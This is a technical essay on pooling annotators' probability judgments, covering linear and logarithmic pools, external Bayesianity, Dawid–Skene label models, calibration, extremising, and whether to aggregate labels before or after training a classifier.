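The derivation assumes that one annotator has the right probabilities. In *Average probabilities, not log odds*, Mennen defends averaging on a similar assumption: one expert is well calibrated and has taken account of all the available information, the others add nothing useful, and nobody knows which expert is which. Mennen concedes that averaging fails when experts have independent evidence. If a claim starts at 10% and two experts each raise it to 25% on separate evidence, it should end at 50%, but any weighted average of their probabilities is 25%.

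Many annotators are closer to this second case. A pharmacist may know how the two medicines interact in the body, and a nurse may have seen patients who took both. Neither is the single reliable annotator, and reweighting them can't combine their knowledge.

In Evans and Guo's less demanding reading, the weight wᵢ measures how well person i's opinion represents appropriate beliefs about the truth, compared with the others' opinions, so no opinion has to be exactly right. The arithmetic stays the same but is less well justified, because Bayes' rule applies to the probabilities of claims that are true or false, and it is less obvious why it should apply to degrees of appropriateness.

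Work on prediction markets offers a justification that doesn't assume anyone is right. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study traders who bet to maximise the expected growth of their wealth. They prove that the market price is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and that each bet redistributes wealth by Bayes' rule. For example, if two equally rich traders give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the price is 0.5, and if the event happens, they end up with 80% and 20% of the money respectively.

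They then compare the market with its best trader by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. Over any sequence of events, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the wealth. For ten annotators with equal starting weights, this limit is about 2.3, however many test questions there are. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Reweighting a linear pool this way is therefore safe even when every annotator is somewhat wrong.

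But the bound compares the pool only with the best individual, and a good combination of partly informed people may do much better than any of them. The weights also become lopsided quickly. If one annotator assigns the right answer a probability of 0.8 on every test question and another assigns it 0.7, the ratio of their weights after fifty questions is almost 800 to 1. The pool then almost ignores the second annotator, who is nearly as good and may know things the first does not.

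Weights can change more slowly than they do under Bayes' rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the growth-maximising share of their wealth. After 150 rounds, wealth was more evenly spread than it would have been under Bayes' rule, and the price depended more on recent outcomes than on old ones. A developer could slow the reweighting of annotators in a similar way, but pooling before updating would then no longer give exactly the same result as pooling afterwards.

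### When the annotators expected the evidence equally

Yang responds to the first experiment with Alice and Bob by weakening the requirement. Under Moderate Commutativity, pooling must commute with learning an event only if all the experts gave that event the same probability beforehand. In that case, the event doesn't show that any of them predicted better than the others.

The linear pool meets this requirement because equal values of cᵢ leave the weights unchanged. One of the two annotators gave "fine", "rude" and "dangerous" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other gave them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose a review of the response has a 0.8 chance of finding no problem if the response is fine and a 0.2 chance otherwise. Both annotators gave this result a probability of 0.44, so the linear pool puts "fine" at 0.73 whether pooling comes before or after updating.

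Yang also proves a converse: with four or more options, only linear pools satisfy Moderate Commutativity together with Pareto and Monotonicity. The last two conditions left only dictatorships when Yang required pooling always to commute. The proof uses an event to which every expert gives the same probability, say 0.3. Each expert's valuation of a plan is then 0.3 times the plan's value to that expert if the event happens plus 0.7 times its value if the event does not. If pooling commutes in both cases, the pooled valuation must be the same mixture of the pooled valuations in the two cases. The experts' valuations in the two cases can vary independently, and only a weighted average preserves every such mixture.

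This greatly weakens the complaint that the linear pool is irrational because it fails to commute. The pool fails to commute when the evidence distinguishes between the experts, which is when changing their weights may be justified. But the developer must still change the weights, and taking an equal-weight average of reports collected after the study leaves them unchanged.

On yes/no questions, the weaker requirement places almost no constraint on pooling. Suppose two annotators share a likelihood L for the evidence but assign different probabilities to "yes". An annotator whose probability of "yes" is p gives the evidence a probability of p × L(yes) + (1−p) × L(no). The two annotators can agree on this figure only if L(yes) equals L(no), which would make the evidence irrelevant to the question. Any relevant evidence therefore also favours one annotator over the other.

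Even Moderate Commutativity can be too strong. Yang compares two pairs of experts who hold identical opinions after learning that there is an outbreak. The first pair had been certain there would be one, while both members of the second pair had given it a 0.1 chance. Within each pair, the experts predicted equally well, so their relative weights stay the same, but a decision-maker might well trust the second pair less. Because the weights must sum to one, the decision-maker can't lower them all to reflect a loss of confidence in everyone. If all of a developer's annotators fail the same test questions, reweighting them will not help, and the developer needs other annotators or independent evidence.

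Yang describes a rule for cautious decision-makers that considers a range of weights and judges each plan by the least favourable one. After the regulator's study, the annotators assign probabilities of 0.94 and 0.5 to the answer being correct. If the first annotator's weight could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the developer would use a probability of 0.61 when deciding whether to show the answer.

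### Learning the weights of a logarithmic pool

The weights of a logarithmic pool can change too. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, start with a probability distribution over possible sets of weights. Each set w defines a pool T_w, which gives the data a probability. Bayes' rule then favours the sets whose pools predicted the data well:

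p(w | data) = c × p(w) × [sum over options x of L(x) × T_w(x)].

This method evaluates combinations of annotators, so it can favour a mixture that predicts better than any individual annotator in it. The reweighted linear pool evaluates each annotator separately.

The weights can be hard to learn. In one of the paper's examples, four experts estimated the probability that a piece of equipment would survive a trial. Their average estimates were 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. The equipment then survived nine trials out of ten. With one choice of starting distribution, the average weights afterwards were 0.26, 0.24, 0.27 and 0.23, so the data barely distinguished the experts. In an artificial example with three experts, much uncertainty about the weights remained after 10,000 observations. All the data concerned a single quantity, and different weights can produce the same pool. For example, if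 three annotators are at −2, 0 and +2 bits, giving all the weight to the middle one produces the same pool as splitting it equally between the other two.

The method is more useful when the sources clearly conflict. Carvalho and colleagues analysed a 1978 flu outbreak at an English boarding school in which 512 of 763 boys fell ill. They pooled two distributions for the number of people each patient infects. One was vague, and the other was much narrower, based on earlier outbreaks and centred on 1.5. The school's outbreak spread unusually fast, and the vague distribution alone gave an estimate of about 3. The learned weight on the vague distribution averaged 0.77, although its 95% interval ran from 0.21 to 0.99.

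For any given weights, the logarithmic pool still commutes with updating, and the order in which several pieces of data arrive doesn't affect the result. To see what fails, suppose the developer thinks the right weights for the two annotators are equally likely to be 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The two resulting pools assign the answer probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which average 0.5. After the study, these rise to 0.92 and 0.57, and the probability of the first set of weights rises to 0.65. Averaging the updated pools using the new probabilities of the weights gives 0.80, the correct probability.

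A developer might instead summarise the updated weights by their averages, 0.62 and 0.38, and apply these to the annotators' updated reports. That gives 0.85, because the study has now changed both the reports and the weights. The safe procedure is either to keep the full distribution over weights, or to learn the weights from separate test questions and hold them fixed when the study arrives. With the second option, pooling and updating on the study commute exactly. In either case, the developer must keep each annotator's reports, because a pooled figure can't be reweighted.

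### Labels as evidence about a hidden truth

The developer can avoid choosing pooling weights by treating each label as an observation, like the result of a medical test. This is the supra-Bayesian approach described earlier, and the best-known version for labels is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, set it out as a story about how a dataset arises:

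1. Each category has a base rate, such as the share of chatbot answers that are correct.
2. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator gives each label to items of each true category.
3. Each item has one true category, which nobody observes.
4. Each annotator who sees the item picks a label at random, with the probabilities that the annotator's confusion matrix gives for the true category.

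Bayesian inference works back from the labels to the true categories, the base rates and the confusion matrices. Suppose for now that the developer knows the matrices of two annotators, one balanced and one lenient.

| Annotator | Votes "correct" when the answer is correct | Votes "correct" when it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A vote of "correct" from the balanced annotator multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 9, while the same vote from the lenient one multiplies them by only 1.6. But the lenient annotator rarely objects to a good answer, so a vote of "incorrect" from them divides the odds by 8. If two annotators with the lenient matrix vote "correct" and the balanced one votes "incorrect", even odds become 1.58 × 1.58 ÷ 9 = 0.28, or a probability of 0.22. Majority voting would accept the answer because it implicitly assumes,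 as Paun and colleagues point out, that annotators are equally expert.

When the matrices are known, this is the corrected product used earlier for private evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls that product a generalized logarithmic pool with weights of one.

Usually the developer has to estimate the matrices, and test questions can help. If an annotator gets nine of ten right, and the developer initially considered every level of accuracy equally likely, the expected accuracy is 10/12, assuming it is the same for both categories. One vote then multiplies the odds by 5 rather than 9, because the annotator's score on only ten questions could be partly luck. Without test questions, the developer can start from a rough guess at the true categories, count how often each annotator agrees with it, use those rates to improve the guess, and repeat. Dawid and Skene used a procedure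 of this kind. The developer can also estimate the matrices while training a classifier on the raw labels.

Many annotators label too few items for this to work well. In one of Paun and colleagues' four datasets, a language game with four categories, the median player labelled 13 items, but a confusion matrix for four categories contains 12 independent numbers. A hierarchical version of the model deals with this by assuming that annotators come from a common population, which pulls the estimates for people with few labels towards the average. In their comparison of six models, those that described annotators individually generally did better, but could overfit if they estimated each annotator without reference to the rest.

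In such a model, the regulator's study is one more observation. The developer multiplies the prior by the probability of the labels and the probability of the study, in either order. If the study depends only on whether the answer is correct, it multiplies the odds on that answer by exactly 4, even when the confusion matrices are unknown. In the example above, the probability rises from 0.22 to 0.53. The study can also change the estimated matrices, and through them the probabilities for every other item those annotators labelled. This answers Mennen's objection, because the developer can learn about the annotators from the study while counting it only once for the item it concerns, and the result is still the same in either order.

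It still matters whether the annotators vote before or after reading the study. Votes cast afterward already reflect the study and are no longer independent of one another, so the developer has to account in the model for the annotators having read it.

The model also assumes that every item has a true category, which is plausible for drug safety but doubtful for whether a joke is funny. Using it requires some reason to think that annotators are usually right, because with two categories and no test questions, a panel that is right 90% of the time can produce the same pattern of votes as a panel that is wrong 90% of the time if the true categories are swapped. Like the multiplicative pool, the model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If most of them believe the same myth, it also rates the few who know better as less reliable. Two of the models that Paun and colleagues compare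 allow some items to be harder than others, which accounts for one source of shared mistakes.

### Annotators whose votes are correlated

Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, model dependence between annotators directly. Each expert has unobserved probabilities for the categories of an item and votes according to them. Kelly and colleagues convert these probabilities, and those of a trained classifier, to log-ratios and assume that the log-ratios jointly follow a normal distribution with unknown correlations. Each new vote then changes the predictions for experts who have not yet voted. If two radiologists nearly always agree, the second one's vote adds little once the first has voted.

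The method is designed to predict the majority vote of a panel of experts while consulting as few of them as possible. For each image, it starts with the classifier's output and estimates the chance that its prediction is wrong. If that chance is above a chosen threshold, it consults the expert whose vote should reduce the uncertainty most, and repeats.

On chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists, this method predicted every majority vote correctly after consulting an average of 2.55 radiologists, compared with 3.16 for the better of two existing methods that the researchers adapted to the task. On images of colon tissue labelled by three pathologists, the figures were 1.58 and 1.82. The method needed fewer votes as it learned about the panel. With a threshold of 1%, it consulted an average of 2.56 radiologists per X-ray over the first 50 of 250 images and 1.57 over the last 50.

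Kelly and colleagues define an error as a wrong prediction of the panel's majority vote, so their results do not show that the method finds the true answer. If the panel shares a misconception, a prediction that matches it would count as correct. This definition suits a hospital that has decided to follow its panel. A developer who wants to know whether medicines are safe would have to add the true answer to the model as another unknown, and would need some items with known answers to learn how the panel's votes relate to it.

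The number of correlations also grows quickly with the number of annotators and categories. Five radiologists and one classifier choosing between two categories require 15 correlations, but a hundred annotators choosing among ten categories would require about 400,000. Kelly and colleagues tested small panels and suggest simpler correlation structures for larger problems.

Like the Dawid–Skene model, the basic version assumes that reliability stays the same over time, so the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. Kelly and colleagues also tried a sequence of 250 images that became much noisier halfway through, which made both the classifier and the experts less accurate. For this test, the method learned only from the 50 most recent images. It consulted more experts as soon as the noise increased, then fewer as it adapted, and still made no errors. Discarding old examples makes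 the result depend on the order of the examples, which a developer should want when annotators are improving, getting tired or facing harder items.

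## Whether a pool that commutes is calibrated

How a developer should judge a pooled label also depends on whether the label is meant to predict a panel's vote or to find the true answer. Labels are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A label of 0.8 can be compared with how often answers with that label are correct, or with the share of annotators who would endorse them.

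### Truth and endorsement

Suppose each annotator in a large group judges 80% of answers correctly and makes mistakes independently of the others. Then 80% of them endorse each correct answer and 20% endorse each incorrect one. A label of 0.8 on every correct answer matches the votes, but all the answers with that label are true. A label of 1 would match the truth but not the votes. If 80% of annotators believe a myth, a label of 0.8 again matches the votes, but it is too high because the answer is false.

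Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability that an answer is correct, not how it changes the share of annotators who endorse it. Suppose eight of ten annotators have a credence of 0.9 in an answer, two have 0.3, and each endorses the answer if they think it more likely than not to be correct. The share of endorsements is 0.8. The regulator's study, which has a likelihood ratio of 4, raises the two doubters to 0.63, so the share rises to 1. If the doubters had started at 0.1, they would have reached only 0.31, and the share would have stayed at 0.8. Applying Bayes' rule to the share gives 0.94, which is wrong in both cases. Commuting with Bayes' rule is therefore no advantage in a label that predicts endorsement, and can matter only for one that estimates whether the answer is correct.

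### Two independent annotators who agree

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, half of them correct. Two annotators each have a separate source of evidence that points the right way 80% of the time, so each reports a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2 that a given answer is correct. Both annotators are calibrated to the truth, because each gives 0.8 to 500 answers, of which 400 are correct.

| Reports | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Share correct | Linear or logarithmic pool |
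|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 320 | 20 | 94% | 0.8 |
| One 0.8, one 0.2 | 160 | 160 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Both 0.2 | 20 | 320 | 6% | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool commutes with updating but is miscalibrated whenever the annotators agree, and later evidence doesn't correct this. If both annotators give an answer a probability of 0.8 and shared evidence then favours it with a likelihood ratio of 4, the pool rises from 0.8 to 0.94, but the correct probability rises from 0.94 to 0.98. The pool's log odds are two bits too low both before and after the update. External Bayesianity guarantees that shared evidence moves the pool by the right amount, but not that the pool was calibrated beforehand.

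Commuting doesn't prevent calibration either. Always adopting the first annotator's report commutes and is calibrated, but it ignores what the second annotator knows. Labelling every answer 0.5, the base rate, is also calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A good label must be informative as well as calibrated. The multiplicative pool produces such labels in this example because the evidence is independent and the base rate is one half.

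### Why averages are underconfident

The linear pool's error in the table is an example of a general theorem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) prove in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if more than one forecast has nonzero weight. The average is underconfident, meaning it stays too close to the base rate.

A short argument shows why. Let Y be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let X be a calibrated annotator's report. Of the answers that receive a report of x, a fraction x are correct, so over the whole dataset the mean of X × Y equals the mean of X². Any calibrated probability must pass this test. For the pooled figure M = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ,

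mean of M × Y = w₁ × (mean of X₁²) + … + wₙ × (mean of Xₙ²).

An average of squares is larger than the square of the average unless the numbers are all equal. The right-hand side is therefore larger than the mean of M² if the annotators ever differ, and M fails the test. M is underconfident because the frequency of correct answers rises more steeply than M does.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the pool's underconfidence is twice the expected disagreement between the forecasts. In the example, someone who trusted the pooled figures would expect an average squared error of 0.189, but the actual error is 0.131. The difference of 0.058 is twice 0.029, the average squared distance between the annotators' reports and their mean. The same disagreement makes pooling worthwhile, since either annotator alone has an error of 0.16, which is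 0.029 more than the pool's.

The theorem assumes calibrated annotators. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) reports a finding by Hora that linear pooling may improve calibration when annotators are overconfident. Suppose the two annotators tick "correct" or "incorrect" instead of giving probabilities, and the developer treats each tick as certain. A tick from either annotator is right only 80% of the time. When both tick "correct", the average is still 1, but the answer is correct 94% of the time, so pooling has removed most of the overconfidence.

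### What calibration requires of the logarithmic pool

In the two-annotator example, the logarithmic pool has the same flaw as the linear pool. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, proves a result that covers both pools. Suppose calibrated forecasters, each with a finite amount of information, sometimes disagree. Then a pooling rule cannot use all the information in their reports if it returns unanimous reports unchanged and otherwise always gives a value strictly between the lowest and highest reports. The logarithmic pool with positive weights meets both conditions if nobody reports 0 or 1. The result doesn't rule out that the pool is calibrated, but if it is, some individual or subgroup must be more informative than the pool.

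Reports of 0 and 1 can affect whether a pool is calibrated, as Satopää's example with a fair die shows. Two people estimate the probability that a roll is even. One learns only whether it is a 1, and reports 0 if it is and 0.6 otherwise. The other learns only whether it is a 6, and reports 1 if it is and 0.4 otherwise. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 0 for a roll of 1, 1 for a roll of 6 and 0.5 for anything else, which are the right probabilities given both reports. The linear pool gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. So the theorem about linear pools has no exact counterpart for logarithmic pools, whose calibration depends on how the annotators' evidence is related.

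Averaging works best when people share most of their information. Satopää cites the 787 visitors to a country fair in 1906 who guessed the weight of an ox they could all see. Their average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. But the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, collected probabilities for political and economic events from participants who probably drew on very different information. The average of their probabilities was underconfident, and moving it away from 0.5 significantly reduced its squared error.

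### Extremising and its forecasting record

Forecasters call this correction extremising. In its usual form, the developer averages the annotators' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor d greater than one:

pooled log-odds = d × (average of the annotators' log-odds).

A factor of 2 corrects the two-annotator example. It turns two reports of 0.8 into 0.94 and leaves a pool of 0.5 unchanged. With n annotators, a factor of 1 gives the equal-weight logarithmic pool and a factor of n gives the multiplicative pool. Factors between 1 and n suit annotators who share some of their evidence.

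Extremising has worked well for some recent AI forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to make ten separate forecasts for each question and then combines them. On a set of questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the plain average had a Brier score, or mean squared error, of 0.1140. Extremising by √3, a factor suggested in earlier theoretical work, lowered this to 0.1085 when applied to the average log-odds and to 0.1076 when applied to the plain average. The factor that would have worked best was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72, very close to √3, for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records).

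Extremising is risky when the individual forecasts are already too confident. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. For the ten models hosted by AI companies, averaging the probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.312 and averaging the log-odds gave 0.360. Answering 0.5 every time would have done better, at 0.25. Forecasts this bad need to move towards 0.5, and extremising moves them further away. A logistic regression trained on earlier questions scored 0.241, and it gave nine of the 15 models negative weights.

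A larger comparison also favours averaging probabilities. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 1,121 pairs from 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench and asked whether each pair could match a stronger third model. For each pair, they fitted one coefficient per model on half of the questions and tested the result on the other half. The linear pool matched or beat the stronger model for 28% of pairs, and the log-odds pool did so for 7%. For calibration, the figures were 69% and 26%.

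The coefficients didn't have to sum to one, so the log-odds version could extremise if that helped. But it had no constant term, so it could move two equal forecasts only towards or away from 0.5. The linear version could scale every probability down, which would explain part of its advantage if the models tended to overestimate how often events happen. With equal weights the two rules were much closer. The linear rule matched or beat the stronger model for 6% of pairs, and the log-odds rule did so for 5%.

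*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), by contrast, prefers averaging log-odds because this did better in its tests, even though it proves that the average probability of several runs has a squared error no greater than the runs' average error. Neither extremising nor averaging log-odds reliably helps, so a developer has to test both on items with known answers.

### Extremising breaks external Bayesianity

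Suppose the two annotators report 0.8 and 0.2, so their log-odds average 0, and the developer extremises by a factor of 2. The regulator's study adds two bits of evidence.

- If the developer pools and extremises first, the result is 2 × 0 + 2 = 2 bits, a probability of 0.80.
- If the annotators update first, the result is 2 × (0 + 2) = 4 bits, a probability of 0.94.

The two orders agree only when the extremising factor is 1. If the factor is right for the original reports, 0.80 is the correct result. Extremising compensates for the way averaging dilutes evidence that only one annotator holds. Averaging doesn't dilute the study, because every annotator has read it, so extremising afterwards counts it twice.

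Extremising also counts a shared base rate more than once, as the multiplicative pool does. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns that summing log-odds does this, and describes pooling with an adjustable factor as a "tempered Bayes" rule.

A developer who knows how far the shared evidence supports an answer can extremise away from that point instead of away from 0.5. If the shared evidence alone would give log-odds of s, the rule is

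pooled log-odds = s + d × (average log-odds − s).

In the example, s is 0 before the study and 2 after it, and the rule gives 0.80 whether pooling or updating comes first. The factor multiplies only the difference between the average and s, which stays the same because the study raises both equally. When d equals the number of annotators, the rule is the corrected product described earlier for private evidence.

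### Recalibrating a model after pooling

Developers often adjust a trained model's probabilities using held-out items with known outcomes. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b:

new log-odds = a × (old log-odds) + b.

Extremising a logarithmic pool is Platt scaling with a slope above one and no intercept. An intercept preserves external Bayesianity because it adds the same amount whether the update on the study comes before or after the scaling, but a slope other than one breaks it. If a developer fits a slope of 2 and later receives the study, the study's two bits belong after the rescaling. Adding them to the model's original log-odds, or to the training labels, would turn them into four.

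If annotators have read the study before giving new labels, the model needs a different recalibration. In the two-annotator example, suppose both have read a study that favours each answer by two bits. When their own evidence also favours the answer, they both report +4 bits, and the correct figure is +6. When their own evidence conflicts, their reports average +2, which is correct. When both have evidence against the answer, they report 0, and the correct figure is −2. A slope of 2 and an intercept of −2 fits all three cases. The old recalibration has the same slope but no intercept, so it is two bits too high in each case.

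No single slope and intercept works if the studies favour some answers and count against others. Two reports of 0.5 could then mean that both annotators had favourable evidence and read an unfavourable study, or that both had unfavourable evidence and read a favourable one. The correct figure is +2 bits in the first case and −2 in the second, but the model receives the same labels in both, so the developer has to record which study applied to which item.

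Recalibration also leaves some errors uncorrected. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling of seven models' forecasts reduced calibration error without materially changing how well the models ranked true outcomes above false ones. It lowered the Brier scores of the four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of the three specially trained models by at most 0.007. If pooling has mixed a pharmacist's report with a guess, rescaling the result can't separate them.

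The held-out outcomes determine which standard the recalibrated model meets. If the developer fits the slope to further votes from the same annotators, the model learns to predict endorsement. In the large group of annotators who are each right 80% of the time, this would keep the model's probability for correct answers at 0.8, however much data the developer used. To calibrate the model to the truth, the developer needs items whose answers the developer knows from another source.

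### Matching the rule to the reports

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, ask when each pooling rule gives exactly the right probability. They define several ways in which two reports about a yes/no question could arise, derive the correct combined probability for each, and check it by simulation. They then measure how much a developer loses by using a different rule. Three of their cases concern the rules that annotators' reports most often call for:

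- **The question is ambiguous.** One source reports the probability under one reading and the other source under the other, as when "Cambridge" might mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If the readings are equally likely, the linear pool is exact.
- **The sources have independent evidence.** One model sees an image and another sees the accompanying text. Both are calibrated and start from even odds. The multiplicative pool is exact.
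- **The sources have independent evidence but exaggerate it.** Each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies. The logarithmic pool is exact, because halving each report's weight cancels the exaggeration.

Tammet and colleagues measure losses with the logarithmic score, which can be interpreted in terms of betting. In each round, a gambler divides all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the pooled probability, at even odds. The score, in bits, is the average number of times their money doubles per round. The table shows how far this score falls below that of a gambler who uses the correct probability.

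| How the reports arise | Linear | Logarithmic | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Exaggerated independent evidence | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

These losses accumulate, so after 100 rounds with independent evidence, a gambler who averages probabilities has about 1/478 as much money as one who multiplies them. The multiplicative pool also loses 0.056 bits per round if the prior is 0.3 instead of 0.5, because it counts the prior twice.

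The logarithmic pool commutes with updating in all three cases but is exact in only one. It is never the worst of the three rules, which makes it a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know how the reports arose. But the simulations don't show how often each case occurs in real labelling, and they involve only two sources.

Tammet and colleagues also varied the extremising factor. The best factor was 2 for calibrated reports with independent evidence, 1 when both sources had seen the same evidence, and 4 when each source reported half the log-odds it should have. Each of these factors eliminated the loss in its case. When each source had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, and a loss of 0.044 bits per round remained. This last case applies to annotators who read the same answer and then look things up separately.

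A developer who compares pooling rules by accuracy may notice none of this. Accuracy is usually the share of cases in which the pooled probability falls on the correct side of 0.5. With two reports and equal weights, the linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools all exceed 0.5 exactly when the reports sum to more than 1. The multiplicative pool exceeds 0.5 when p₁p₂ > (1−p₁)(1−p₂), which simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1, and the logarithmic pool only takes square roots of both sides. The three rules therefore make the same decisions and have the same accuracy, even when their probabilities differ widely. With more annotators, the linear pool can fall on a different side of 0.5 from the other two, but extremising still can't change a decision, because multiplying log-odds by a positive factor never changes their sign.

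The rules do differ at other thresholds. Suppose a developer sends an answer for human review whenever the pooled probability of a fault exceeds the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of releasing a faulty answer. In the simulations with independent evidence, the three rules cost the same when that ratio was 0.5. At 0.2, the avoidable cost per answer was 0.165 under the multiplicative pool and 0.182 under a mismatched rule. A developer who shows medical answers only above a probability of 0.9 should therefore compare pooling rules at 0.9, where two independent reports of 0.8 exceed the threshold under the multiplicative pool but not under the other two.

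## Pooling before or after training a classifier

The thresholds above apply to answers that annotators have already judged. Most developers also want probabilities for new items, so they train a classifier on the labels. They can pool the labels before training, or keep them separate and pool the predictions afterwards.

Suppose annotators mark social media posts as "toxic" or "not toxic". A developer could use any of four pipelines:

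1. Take the majority vote on each post and train a classifier on the winning labels.
2. Average the votes on each post into a soft label and train on that.
3. Train on every raw label, so that a post with three votes supplies three training examples.
4. Train a model to predict each annotator's labels, then pool the predictions for a new post. A cheaper version trains one network with a separate output, or head, for each annotator.

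### When averaging and fitting can be swapped

Developers usually train classifiers to minimise log loss on the recorded labels. Suppose a fraction p(k) of a post's labels are k, and the classifier gives that label a probability of q(k). The average loss over the post's labels is

−[p(1) log q(1) + … + p(K) log q(K)].

This is also the loss on a single soft label p. So if every post has the same number of labels, the second and third pipelines minimise the same quantity, even with a small dataset or a crude model. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove a similar result for a method that randomly draws one of each post's labels on every pass through the data. The expected loss is the same as with soft labels, but the random draws make each training step noisier, especially for posts that annotators disagree on.

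Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, split this loss into two parts. One is the entropy of the labels, which the classifier can't change. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, which measures how far the classifier's distribution is from the annotators' and is zero only when the two are equal. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the classifier therefore outputs the frequency of each label among posts of the same kind. If annotator i supplies a share wᵢ of those labels and uses label k with frequency fᵢ(k), that output is

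q(k) = w₁f₁(k) + … + wₙfₙ(k),

which is the linear pool of the annotators' label distributions.

By the same argument, a model trained only on annotator i's labels recovers fᵢ. Averaging these models with the same weights also gives q, so the order of averaging and fitting doesn't matter. If two annotators label equal numbers of some kind of post and call it toxic with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the result is 0.6 in either order.

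The logarithmic pool can give different results before and after training. Suppose both annotators vote on every post, independently of each other, and the developer treats each vote as a probability of 0.9 for the chosen label. The logarithmic pool of two votes is then 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1, and a classifier trained on these targets outputs their mean, 0.58. If the developer instead trains one model per annotator on the same votes, the models output 0.82 and 0.34, and their logarithmic pool is 0.61. The linear pool gives 0.58 in both orders. Of the two operations, the linear pool therefore commutes only with training, and the logarithmic pool only with updating on new evidence.

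### Why fitting is not updating

A classifier's output of 0.60 estimates how often annotators apply a label to a certain kind of post. The first annotator may have called 90% of the posts toxic while feeling certain about each one. Another thousand labels from the same two people would make the estimate more precise without changing either person's beliefs. External Bayesianity concerns what happens when people update their beliefs on new evidence.

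The difference matters when new evidence arrives. Suppose the annotators learn that a phrase in these posts is a coded insult, and the average rate at which they call such posts toxic rises from 0.60 to 0.80. A classifier trained on equal numbers of old and new labels outputs 0.70, which averages the annotators' old and new beliefs. An annotator who updates by Bayes' rule replaces the old belief with the new one. Collecting more new labels moves the classifier's output towards 0.80 only gradually. The developer could instead discard the old labels, or mark which labels are new during training and then have the model predict new labels.

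### When one annotator labels more than the other

The swap requires the same weights before and after training, and the way a developer assigns posts to annotators can change those weights unnoticed. Suppose each post gets one label, and the first annotator labels 80% of the posts of this kind. A classifier trained on the labels outputs

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Separate models still recover 0.9 and 0.3, and pooling them equally gives 0.60. The correct probability for the next label from this workforce is 0.78, while 0.60 gives each annotator equal weight. The developer can get either figure by pooling before or after training. Weighting the separate models by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.78, and weighting each raw label by the inverse of its annotator's share gives 0.60.

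The effect is harder to correct if each annotator's share of the labels varies with the subject. Suppose each annotator treats football and political posts alike, but the first labels 80% of the football posts and only 20% of the political ones. A classifier trained on all the labels outputs 0.78 for football and 0.42 for politics, so it rates football posts as more toxic even though neither annotator does. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe the same problem with majority votes, where two sentences containing the same offensive phrase can receive opposite labels because different people judged them.

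The second and third pipelines can also give different results when annotators label different numbers of posts. If the first annotator labels every post and the second labels only half of them, the soft labels average 0.9 on half the posts and 0.6 on the rest, so a classifier trained on them outputs 0.75. Training on raw labels gives 0.70, because posts with two labels count twice.

### Majority votes, restricted models and small datasets

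A majority vote discards the margin, so the classifier learns how often each label wins the vote. If each annotator independently calls a kind of post toxic with probability 0.7, the majority label is "toxic" with probability 0.78 for three annotators and 0.92 for eleven. Adding annotators makes the classifier more confident even though the proportion of people who find the posts toxic hasn't changed.

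*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) models m annotators who apply the same logistic rule with independent noise. Training a classifier on all their labels recovers the right probabilities, but training it on majority votes multiplies the log-odds by a factor that grows roughly as √m. Majority voting therefore pushes the classifier's probabilities towards 0 or 1, which is wrong for predicting endorsement but can be useful for estimating the truth.

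How useful it is to pool labels before training depends on how often annotators make mistakes. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the error rate of a majority vote when annotators make errors independently. With three annotators who are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong about 35% of the time, so the developer gains little by reducing three labels to one. The paper's theorems favour keeping labels separate when error rates are high or annotators are few, but they compare upper bounds on a classifier's error, not the errors themselves.

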